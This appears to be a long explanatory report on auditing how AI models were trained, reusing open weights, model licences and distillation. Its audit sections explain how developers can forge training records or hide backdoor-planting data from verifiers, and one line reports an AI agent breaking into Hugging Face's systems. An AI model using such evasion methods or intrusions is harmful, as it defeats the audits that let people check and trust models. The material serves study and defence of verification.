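Earlier schemes accept small differences and look for large ones. One of them, proof-of-learning, dates from 2021. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would manage training data, explains how the trust could use it to check that a developer had trained only on the trust's data:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them.
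2. The verifier picks an interval, loads the checkpoint at its start, Wᵢ₋₁, and repeats the training on the recorded data.
3. The verifier compares the result, Ŵᵢ, with the developer's next checkpoint, Wᵢ, and rejects the record if

   2‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) > ε

The formula divides the distance between the two results by the average distance the weights moved during the interval, and ε is the tolerance. Checking every interval would mean repeating the whole training, so the verifier checks only a few.

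Researchers soon found ways to forge such records. A developer can start from weights that it claims are random but that are already close to the final ones, or construct training texts that move the weights to values it has chosen. Proof-of-learning was meant for ownership disputes, in which a thief gains nothing if a forgery costs as much as training the model. A developer with something to hide in its data may be willing to spend that much.

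Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore set a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, and proposed two new defences. The first uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. The developer has to compute its random seed from the hashes of all n training texts and a number r of its choice:

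s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the texts. If the developer alters one text to suit a particular moment in training, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the order, and the text no longer suits that moment.

The second defence relies on the fact that models remember text best just after training on it. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates

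M(d, W) = (average loss on texts held out of training) − (loss on d)

This number should jump at the first checkpoint after the point in training where the developer says it used d. Testing 1 percent of the texts in every interval takes the verifier about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training. In experiments with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, the test detected invented checkpoints and intervals in which the developer had skipped some of the declared data.

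The method is much weaker against undeclared data, because the verifier cannot test for texts it has never seen. Retraining reveals such texts if the verifier picks the right interval. Choi and colleagues added computer code worth 5 percent of one interval's data, and the retrained weights differed clearly from the reported ones. The weights had also moved unusually far in that interval, so the verifier could tell which interval to retrain. But the added code came to about 25 million tokens, roughly sixty times the amount of poisoned text that was enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

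The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out. The model writes much of the training text during the run, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. Moonshot used reinforcement learning heavily in K3's post-training.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the checks into the training run. Their software runs on the developer's machines, records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, and immediately replays a random 1 percent of the steps. This slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter model by at most 19 percent. Unlike Choi and colleagues' method, it detected added text almost every time at the amounts known to plant a backdoor. However, Liu and Sharma spread the added text evenly over the run in their experiments. If a developer put all its tampering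 in one recorded step, replaying 1 percent of the steps would catch it only 1 percent of the time.

Liu and Sharma's practical version also assumes that the developer cannot forge or modify the recording program, even though the developer controls the computers it runs on. Cryptographic proofs of each step could remove that assumption, but they are very slow. One system Liu and Sharma cite needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and K3 has 280,000 times as many.

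### How Open-1B makes every step repeatable

Donaghy and colleagues work at Gensyn, a company building a market in which strangers rent out computing power. Gensyn has to check work from machines it does not control, so it developed RepOps, a library of mathematical operations that return identical bits on different chips. Gensyn's paper *Verde* describes the library and the checking protocol that uses it. Open-1B, with 1.6 billion parameters, is the first language model the company has pretrained this way.

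RepOps adds numbers in the same fixed order on all hardware. It rounds after every multiplication and again after every addition. It also treats numbers very close to zero as zero, because Apple's chips do. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position, so the result does not depend on which chip computes it.

The data also has a fixed order, determined by the seed, 42, and the list of files. The software joins the documents in that order and cuts them into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. If there are R GPUs, GPU r gets the windows whose number leaves a remainder of r when divided by R. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU reads each window, but not which windows belong to each training step.

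After every step, the cluster computed a hash of the data, the weights, the gradients (the corrections training makes to the weights) and the optimizer state, which holds running averages used to scale those corrections. Gensyn published these hashes, the corpus and a full checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor can replay a step on one machine, which may have an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or just an ordinary processor:

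1. The auditor loads the weights and optimizer state from before the step.
2. The audit software reconstructs the text for that step. For most of the run this is 1,152 windows, or 4.72 million tokens.
3. It processes them in 288 small batches of four, taking the part of each of the original 48 GPUs in turn.
4. It adds up the gradients in the same pairs and groups as the cluster did, and updates the weights.
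5. It computes the hash of the result, which has to match the published hash exactly.

There is no tolerance within which a developer could hide a change. But replaying the whole run takes too long for one person. One of Gensyn's eight-GPU machines processed about 42,000 tokens a second without hashing. At that speed, a single NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, would need about 15 minutes for one step and about 2.4 years for all the steps. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to share the work.

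Sharing the work of replaying a training run is better for finding fraud than for ruling it out. Anyone can confirm a reported mismatch by replaying the same step, so nobody has to trust the person who reported it, but a person who reports a match may not have run the step at all. Donaghy and colleagues write that the run produces a single hash that proves the model was trained as declared, but the hash proves this only to someone who has replayed every step or trusts those who did.

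### How much a partial audit catches

The run had 80,957 steps. (At 4.72 million tokens each, 400 billion tokens would take about 85,000, but the last tenth of the training used steps twice as large.) If k of N steps are altered and auditors check n steps at random, the chance that they find at least one altered step is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

For 1,000 checked steps, this gives:

| Altered steps | Chance of finding at least one |
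|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 50 | 46% |
| 250 | 95.5% |

A developer who slipped one poisoned document into each of 250 steps would therefore probably be caught. But all 250 documents would fit in a single step, taking up less than a tenth of its text. It is unclear whether a model would learn a backdoor from one step, but if it did, auditors would have to check 95 percent of the run for a 95 percent chance of finding that step.

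The calculation also assumes that auditors can check any step on its own. With the published files, they can do this only for the first step after a checkpoint, because the later steps have only hashes, from which the weights can't be recovered. To check step 12,345, an auditor has to start from checkpoint 12,300 and replay 45 steps. The average is about 50 steps, which take half a day on an H100. Checking 1,000 random steps requires replaying about 35,000 steps without overlaps, or 43 percent of the run. Every replayed step is also checked, so the auditors would have a 43 percent chance of finding even a single altered step.

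Auditors could instead replay ten complete intervals of 100 steps, or 1,000 steps in total. If the 250 altered steps are scattered at random, this still has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the developer has put them all in three intervals, the chance is less than 4 percent. A small audit budget is therefore usually enough to detect careless tampering, but not tampering by a developer who anticipates how the auditors will sample.

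### The price of exact arithmetic

Gensyn measured the training speed of the same architecture with RepOps and with PyTorch, the standard software, on its 48 GPUs:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Times slower than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | 1 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 129,100 | 8.8 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 217,500 | 5.2 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 169,400 | 6.7 |

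Donaghy and colleagues report that training with RepOps takes about five times as long as optimised training. That figure excludes hashing, which the real run needed and which added about six seconds per step. The slow network between Gensyn's machines also narrowed the gap, because it delayed PyTorch more than RepOps. On a single machine, the 8-bit version was 6.8 times slower, also without hashing.

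The 8-bit arithmetic made the run affordable but made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, its loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch version, so it gave the correct next token a probability about 18 percent lower on average. Training took a month, and the budget did not cover more data. Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, which trained on ten times as much text in its main stage, averages 31.9 on ten benchmarks, against 25.4 for Open-1B. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, OLMo 2 1B scores 67.5 and Open-1B scores 48.6. Open-1B does better on a set of hard science questions, by 36.2 to 26.1. The comparison does not show how much of the overall gap comes from training on less data and how much from the arithmetic.

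Exact replay can add much less overhead in other settings. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in which all 2,100 replayed steps matched bit for bit. Its exact arithmetic slowed training by about 9 to 13 percent. These runs had 300 steps each and used short texts, so the slowdown may not be the same in pretraining.

A developer has to plan for exact replay before training starts, because if the software does not keep the additions in a fixed order, nobody can recover that order afterwards. Training also takes several times as much memory as running the model, so for a model of K3's size, auditors would need a cluster to replay even one step at a reasonable speed.

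### What an exact replay does not prove

If auditors replayed every step of Open-1B's training and all the hashes matched, they would know that the declared code and data had produced the weights. Because a public rule generates all of Open-1B's random numbers from one seed, the auditors could also rule out the kind of attack that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, in which the developer trains on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers.

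Auditors would still depend on Gensyn because they would be checking the company's work with its own software, RepOps, which the paper calls proprietary. An independent implementation that produced the same hashes would remove this dependence. The audit also covers only pretraining, since Open-1B is a base model with no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

An exact replay also reproduces any mistakes. In an early version of the run, a fault in the 8-bit attention code set some gradients to zero. The team found it because other numbers in the model kept growing. A replay would have had the same fault, so the hashes would have matched at every step.

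Poisoned data also passes the audit if the developer has declared it. Four-fifths of Open-1B's corpus is web text from public collections, and Gensyn relied mostly on filtering others had already done. The corpus has 332 million documents, and reading one per second would take more than ten years. If an outsider's poisoned pages are among them, every replay will include those pages and every hash will match. Auditors can search the corpus for suspicious text, but they need some idea of what to search for.

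The data, code and seed determine the weights, but nobody can work out from 400 billion tokens of text how the model will answer a particular question. Auditors still have to run the model. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that auditors can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in it.

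## What others may build from published weights

Most people who download an open-weight model run it or build on it rather than audit it, and they can do both without knowing how the developer trained it. Once they have K3's weights, Moonshot has no technical means of stopping them from copying, changing or selling the model. The licence determines which of these they may legally do.

### Ways to reuse a model

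Hosting a model does not change its weights. Moonshot AI's page for K3 gives commands for starting a server with two public inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, so a host mainly needs hardware.

Quantization makes the weight files smaller with some loss of accuracy, and volunteers do most of it. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, counts 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of these. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems this year, the safeguards of closed models blocked the company's attempts to analyse the attack code, so it used a quantized GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

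Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A common set-up needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and the optimizer's two running averages. For K3 that comes to

2.8 × 10¹² × 16 bytes ≈ 45 terabytes

which would fill about twenty of the eight-chip servers that can each run the model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoids most of this cost. It freezes a weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only part it trains:

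W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that scales the change. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns and a rank of 16, the number of trainable values is

full fine-tuning: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864

LoRA: 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144

or 256 times fewer with LoRA. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes it. People can share the small matrices, called an adapter, as a separate file, but the file is useless without the base weights. An adapter is usually enough to teach a style or a narrow task. It may be too small for a large body of new knowledge.

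Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one model without any training. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ and θ₂ for two fine-tuned versions, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change to keep. Someone could try to combine a version tuned for legal work with one tuned for Polish, and would not need an accelerator to do it. The two sets of changes can interfere, so the result needs testing. The method generally requires models with a common ancestor, because models that started from different random weights store similar abilities in different ways.

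Continued pretraining means training the model further to predict the next token, using a large new corpus. It needs as much memory as full fine-tuning but far more text and computing time. Moonshot did not publish K3's base model, so anyone continuing K3's pretraining has to start from the finished assistant and will probably have to repeat some post-training afterwards. People can also train a different model on K3's outputs, which is called distillation.

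### What the K3 licence allows

The licence grants, free of charge, the rights to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the model, and it explicitly covers fine-tuning. The first of its five numbered clauses requires copies to include the copyright and permission notices and users to obey the law.

Clause 2 concerns "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders access to a model in a way that lets them meaningfully control its inputs, parameters or training data. If a company in this business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any twelve consecutive months, including revenue unrelated to K3, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose, not only hosting. The definition excludes products that embed the model in particular features and services that merely relay requests to other hosts.

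The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, and predicts that Moonshot will get a share of the hosts' revenue. The rule is new. K2's licence, which Willison quotes, was the standard MIT licence plus a requirement about displaying the model's name.

Interconnected also points out a legal risk in contracting with Moonshot. A US company could host earlier Kimi models without dealing with Moonshot, and it was unclear whether the government could forbid that, because a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract is plainly a transaction, so the Commerce Department could try to block it or sanctions could prohibit it.

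Clause 3 requires a commercial product that uses K3 or a derivative to display "Kimi K3" prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. This revenue threshold is twelve times the one for hosts, which is $20 million a year.

Clause 4 exempts internal use and access through Moonshot's own products or its certified inference partners from the hosting and display rules. The licence defines internal use narrowly, as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. A large cloud company could let its staff search internal documents with K3, but it would arguably lose the exemption if it sold software that K3 had written.

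Clause 5 excludes Moonshot's liability and provides the model and its outputs "as is", with no warranty of any kind, including that the model does not infringe anyone's rights. If a court found that K3's weights contained a copy of a novel, users could not recover their losses from Moonshot under the licence. They also could not have checked for the novel beforehand, because they do not have the training data.

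Many AI developers use MIT or Apache 2.0, which are general software licences. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, and the terms below come from the Llama 3.1 version.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agreement | Never | Never | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Model hosts with over $20 million in yearly group revenue |
| Display of the name | No | No | "Built with Llama", whatever the product's size | "Kimi K3", for large products |
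| Forbidden uses | None listed | None listed | Meta's list | None beyond the law |
| Training other models on outputs | No rule | No rule | Allowed, but the name of a model released to others must begin with "Llama" | No rule |
| Warranty | None | None | None | None |

Apache 2.0 also requires people to mark the files they changed, and it grants them a licence to the contributors' relevant patents, which neither MIT nor the K3 licence mentions. Meta's threshold is based on a company's size when Llama 3.1 came out, so a company that grows past it later does not need a new agreement, whereas a company hosting K3 needs one once it passes $20 million.

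It is uncertain how well these terms would hold up in court. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, because a training program, not a person, sets the numbers. If it doesn't cover them, a developer would have to rely on contract law, which is weaker against someone who got the files from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

### Different terms for the same model

A customer who uses a model through a host must also accept the host's terms, which can be stricter than the developer's licence. Databricks, a data and cloud company that offers Kimi models, forbids customers from using the models, their derivatives or their outputs to "build, train, distill, develop, or improve" anything that competes with the Kimi models. The ban covers ordinary products and services as well as AI systems. Databricks may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a violation.

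Suppose two companies use K3 to generate the same training examples, one on its own machines and the other through a host with Databricks' terms. Both then train a competing model on the examples. Only the company that used the host has broken a rule, but no one could tell from the examples which company made them.

### Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding assistant, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company chose a model to start from. It compared candidates on coding knowledge, on how well they predicted its own code and on their ability to keep track of a changing state, and also considered how efficiently they ran. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, and trained it further in two stages:

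1. In continued pretraining, the model learned from a large corpus that was mostly code, first in sequences of 32,000 tokens and later of 256,000. A short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks followed.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted each programming task several times with the same tools as in Cursor's product. Cursor added rewards for coding style and clear communication, and a length penalty to discourage long work on easy tasks.

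Cursor used a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to test how continued pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted code better after continued pretraining also earned higher rewards after the same amount of reinforcement learning. This was evidence that the costly first stage would improve the results of the second.

The hosting company Fireworks AI ran the model's attempts on its own clusters, and Cursor sent Fireworks updated weights after every training step. The changes compressed to a few gigabytes, even though training could alter any of the trillion weights.

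| Benchmark | K2.5, tested by Cursor | K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | Not given | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The extra training clearly helped, but the size of the gain depends on the test. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's engineers and uses the software in which Composer 2 trained, so some of the gain may come from familiarity. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain almost disappears with Moonshot's score for K2.5 as the baseline.

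Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that the company confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model went into the base, Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computation as had gone into the base. That ratio is a poor measure of K2.5's contribution, because Cursor's training would have achieved much less without a capable model to start from.

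Kimi licences already required large products to display the model's name. Cursor had announced annualised revenue above $1 billion in November 2025. That is more than $80 million a month, about four times the threshold in K2's licence. Moonshot did not publicly object. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it congratulated Cursor and said that the company used K2.5 through Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's technical report, published later in the same month as the statement, names K2.5 as the base.

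The K3 licence would probably not have required Cursor to name its base model. A coding assistant looks like an end-user product rather than Model as a Service, and the display rule does not apply to access through a certified partner.

### R1 1776

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had modified mainly to change the model's behaviour. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model under the MIT licence, refused some politically sensitive questions and answered others with the Chinese government's position. Perplexity said it could not use R1 "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", as eWeek reported.

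*R1 1776*, an entry in the AI tools directory There's AI For That, summarises the method. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected about 40,000 user prompts in several languages. It then trained R1 further on these prompts, paired with answers that had sound reasoning traces.

Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card describes two checks. In the first, human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised replies to more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects. In the second, Perplexity compared the model with the original R1 on several benchmarks, including mathematics, and found that the two performed about equally well. Perplexity concluded that it had removed the censorship without harming the model's reasoning.

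Perplexity ran both checks itself and also chose the training topics. A test on the same topics would not show how the model handles other topics. Because the weights of both models are public, outsiders can test the claim by putting new questions to each. They should ask in Chinese as well as English, since CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking differed greatly between the two languages.

Perplexity published its modified R1 weights under the MIT licence and offered the model through its own API. R1's licence did not require it to pay DeepSeek or ask permission. Offering a modified K3 through its own API would count as Model as a Service, so a company with more than $20 million in revenue would first need an agreement with Moonshot.

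### How much people build on open weights

Hugging Face now hosts more than 3 million public models. More than 170,000 of them derive from Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the site's autumn report. The summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day. Google's models were next, with 82,506 derivatives. The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 build on Chinese models.

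*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months. The article compares the download figure with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but the counts may not be comparable. Alibaba's total averages 500 million downloads a month, while *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found 154 million Qwen downloads on Hugging Face in February, when a new version came out. The report tracked only about 1,500 mainstream text models, which may explain part of the difference. Alibaba may also have included downloads from other sites.

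Even a consistent download count is a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches a small model for a nightly test adds 365 downloads a year. A cloud company that fetches K3 once and serves it to a million customers may add only one. This heavily favours small models. In The AI Wire's summary, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. One small model from before 2026, which converts sentences into numbers for search, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

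Model families can rank differently by use than by downloads. Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hosts. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed 31 percent of the tokens in OpenRouter's open-model data and Xiaomi's processed 27 percent, although Qwen had far more downloads than either. The data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, which puts a family with many models, such as Qwen, at a disadvantage. Both measures show Chinese models overtaking American ones in 2025.

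Derivative counts rely on uploaders to tag the base model, and they miss models that never appear on Hugging Face, such as Composer 2. A routine file conversion can also count as much as months of training. If Hugging Face's summer count includes all the GGUF conversions of Qwen, those conversions make up 19 percent of it. Lambert and Brand exclude such conversions and models with five or fewer downloads, and they still find that Qwen was the base for 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026.

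### What builders do not get

Cursor could train K2.5 further on code, but it could not remove anything from the data Moonshot had used. A company that learns that K3 was trained on a pirated book can try to stop the model from quoting it, but only someone with the original data and training code could retrain K3 without the book. Builders also have to keep K3's tokenizer and most of its architecture, because the weights work only with these or something very similar.

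A modified model does not improve when the developer releases a better one. To benefit from K3.1 Pro, a company with its own fine-tuned K3 would have to repeat its training and testing. Instead of retraining, it could try adding its old weight changes to K3.1 Pro, as in merging. That might work because K3.1 Pro is itself a further-trained K3, but the new training may conflict with the old changes. Moonshot could also tighten the licence for later models, as it did between K2 and K3, or keep their weights private. The K3 licence has no expiry date, so companies could keep using K3, but they would have to maintain it themselves.

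Derivatives can also inherit faults that nobody has found. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that if developers share neither data nor code, their decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on their work. Faults can pass through several generations of models. Perplexity's model card lists 11 fine-tuned versions of R1 1776, 12 quantized versions and a merge, all of which may carry faults from DeepSeek's training or Perplexity's.

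Further training does not reliably remove such faults. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities or safeguards that the builder meant to keep, so the builder has to test the modified version even if others have audited the original.

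## How one model is trained on another's outputs

Fine-tuning and merging start from a model's own weights, so the result is as large as the original. Someone who wants some of K3's abilities in a model that runs on a single GPU has to train a different model. The usual method is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. Developers also use distillation on their own models, as Moonshot did when it combined nine specialised versions of K3 into one.

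### What counts as distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, using only the outputs of another, the teacher. The student has its own weights and can be smaller than the teacher or have a different architecture. It may imitate the teacher well on some tasks and badly on others. Copying K3's weights, by contrast, produces an identical model that is just as expensive to run.

In its simplest form, distillation is ordinary fine-tuning on text that a model wrote. Training on text that people wrote works the same way, but few would call it distillation. Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, treats the two as much the same in the post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. According to the post, American developers pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, while Chinese developers get similar text from American models, mainly because it is cheaper.

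In reinforcement learning with a model as grader, the student writes an answer and another model scores it. The student learns how good its answer was but sees no better one, and a single score for a long answer does not show which step went wrong. Most researchers would not call this distillation, but Anthropic counts grading by its models as distillation in a statement quoted in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Estimates of how much distillation contributes therefore depend partly on the definition.

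### The original method

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to compress a large classifier, or the average of several, into a small one that needs less compute to run. In ordinary training, a photo labelled "BMW" teaches a classifier only that the answer is "BMW". The large classifier, called the teacher, might also give "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a much smaller one. The small classifier, called the student, can learn from these probabilities that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot.

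As when a host samples text from a language model, the teacher's probabilities are proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the raw score for an answer and T is the temperature. A higher T evens them out. Suppose the teacher's scores are 4, 2 and 0:

| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

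The student trains on the softened probabilities, with its own temperature set to the same value. Where the correct answers are known, it also trains on those. The loss is a weighted average of the two parts:

L = w · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − w) · (−log q\*)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and q\* is the probability the student gives to the correct answer at temperature 1. The weight w is usually well above one half. Softening shrinks the gradients of the first part by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that part by T² to keep the two parts in balance.

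The wrong answers share only 13 percent of the probability at temperature 1, so a student can get close to the minimum loss while learning little about them. At temperature 2 they share a third. Suppose a student scores the BMW correctly but swaps the scores of the garbage truck and the carrot. The first part of the loss then pushes the carrot's score down about three times as hard at temperature 2 as at temperature 1. The student therefore learns more from the softened probabilities about which answers the teacher treats as similar.

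Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at temperature 20, it made 74. Some of that improvement might have been possible without the large network, because the smaller one was first trained without any of the standard techniques against overfitting.

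In another run, the researchers removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. The student recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test after they corrected the single number that set its general tendency to answer "3". They chose the correction using the test results, which makes the figure slightly too high. The student had still learned most of what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

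### Training on the teacher's text

A language model chooses among tokens, so the same method can work at every position in a text, with roughly 160,000 probabilities per position for K3. Most distillers train the student only on the teacher's text. They collect prompts, have the teacher answer them, discard the bad answers and fine-tune the student on the rest, with the same loss as in pretraining. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that on average this pushes the student in the same direction as training on the full probabilities, because the teacher picks tokens in proportion to them. But each answer shows only one choice at each position. If the three options in the table above were tokens, a distiller would need about 60 samples at that position to see the least likely one once.

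The best-known models made this way are the six that DeepSeek released in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned four Qwen and two Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. Many of these samples contained reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these six models. It also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, to see whether a small model could do as well without training on another model's outputs.

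| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
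| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored higher on every benchmark than the one trained by reinforcement learning, and led by more than 25 points on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better and takes less compute for teaching a small model to reason, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, which had needed a great deal of reinforcement learning. It also tests only one recipe for training without a teacher.

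DeepSeek overstated its results when it wrote that its smallest student model outperformed the best closed models. The student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics but did much worse than both on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Neither of those two models was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, a closed reasoning model, scored 79.2 on the AIME mathematics test.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. A later DeepSeek student with only 8 billion parameters, distilled from an updated R1, scored 86 percent on the same AIME problems, higher than the original R1. More significantly, many developers now also train the student on text it writes itself.

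### Letting the student write and the teacher score

A student model trained on its teacher's text learns to continue good reasoning, because the teacher rarely makes the mistakes a weaker model makes. When the student later makes such a mistake, the text it must continue is unlike its training data, so its next tokens are likely to be even worse. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner gets into.

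On-policy distillation avoids the problem by having the student write and the teacher comment:

1. The student writes an answer y to a prompt x.
2. The teacher reads the whole answer in one pass and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. For each token, the training program calculates

   Aₜ = log p_T(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

   where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's.
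4. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher would have given it 90 percent, A is 0.59. If the teacher would have given it 5 percent, A is −2.30. Over many answers, this minimises the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

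KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σ_v p_S(v) · log(p_S(v) / p_T(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This reverse version is large when the student often writes things the teacher would not. The forward version swaps p_S and p_T and is large when the student misses things the teacher would write. A small student cannot match a large teacher everywhere, so with the forward version it may spread its probability over too many tokens and produce text the teacher never would. The reverse version usually gives better but less varied text. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) found in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* that the best choice depends on the task. In their experiments with small Google models on summarisation and arithmetic, on-policy distillation improved the students about twice as much as earlier methods did.

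In an example from Thinking Machines, the student is asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan and treats the question as an arithmetic problem. The teacher gives low probabilities to the tokens that begin this wrong line of reasoning. It does not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from what the student has already written.

Training takes much less computation when the teacher scores every token the student writes. The Qwen team reported that a student already trained on a teacher's text scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024. From that starting point, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU-hours. Thinking Machines got a similar result with a Qwen model of 8 billion parameters. Training on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60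 percent, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70 percent. The company estimates that reaching 70 percent with the teacher's text alone would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation. As with R1's students, these figures exclude the computation used to make the teacher.

On-policy distillation is much better at teaching skills than facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports synthetic experiments on four models. The student's accuracy rose from near zero to above 95 percent when it was taught a skill it lacked, but never got much above 30 percent when it was taught facts it lacked. The teacher gave the right digits high probability, but the student still spread its probability over several candidates. Training the student on text the teacher wrote is the more promising way to teach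 facts, because the text contains them.

### Merging several teachers

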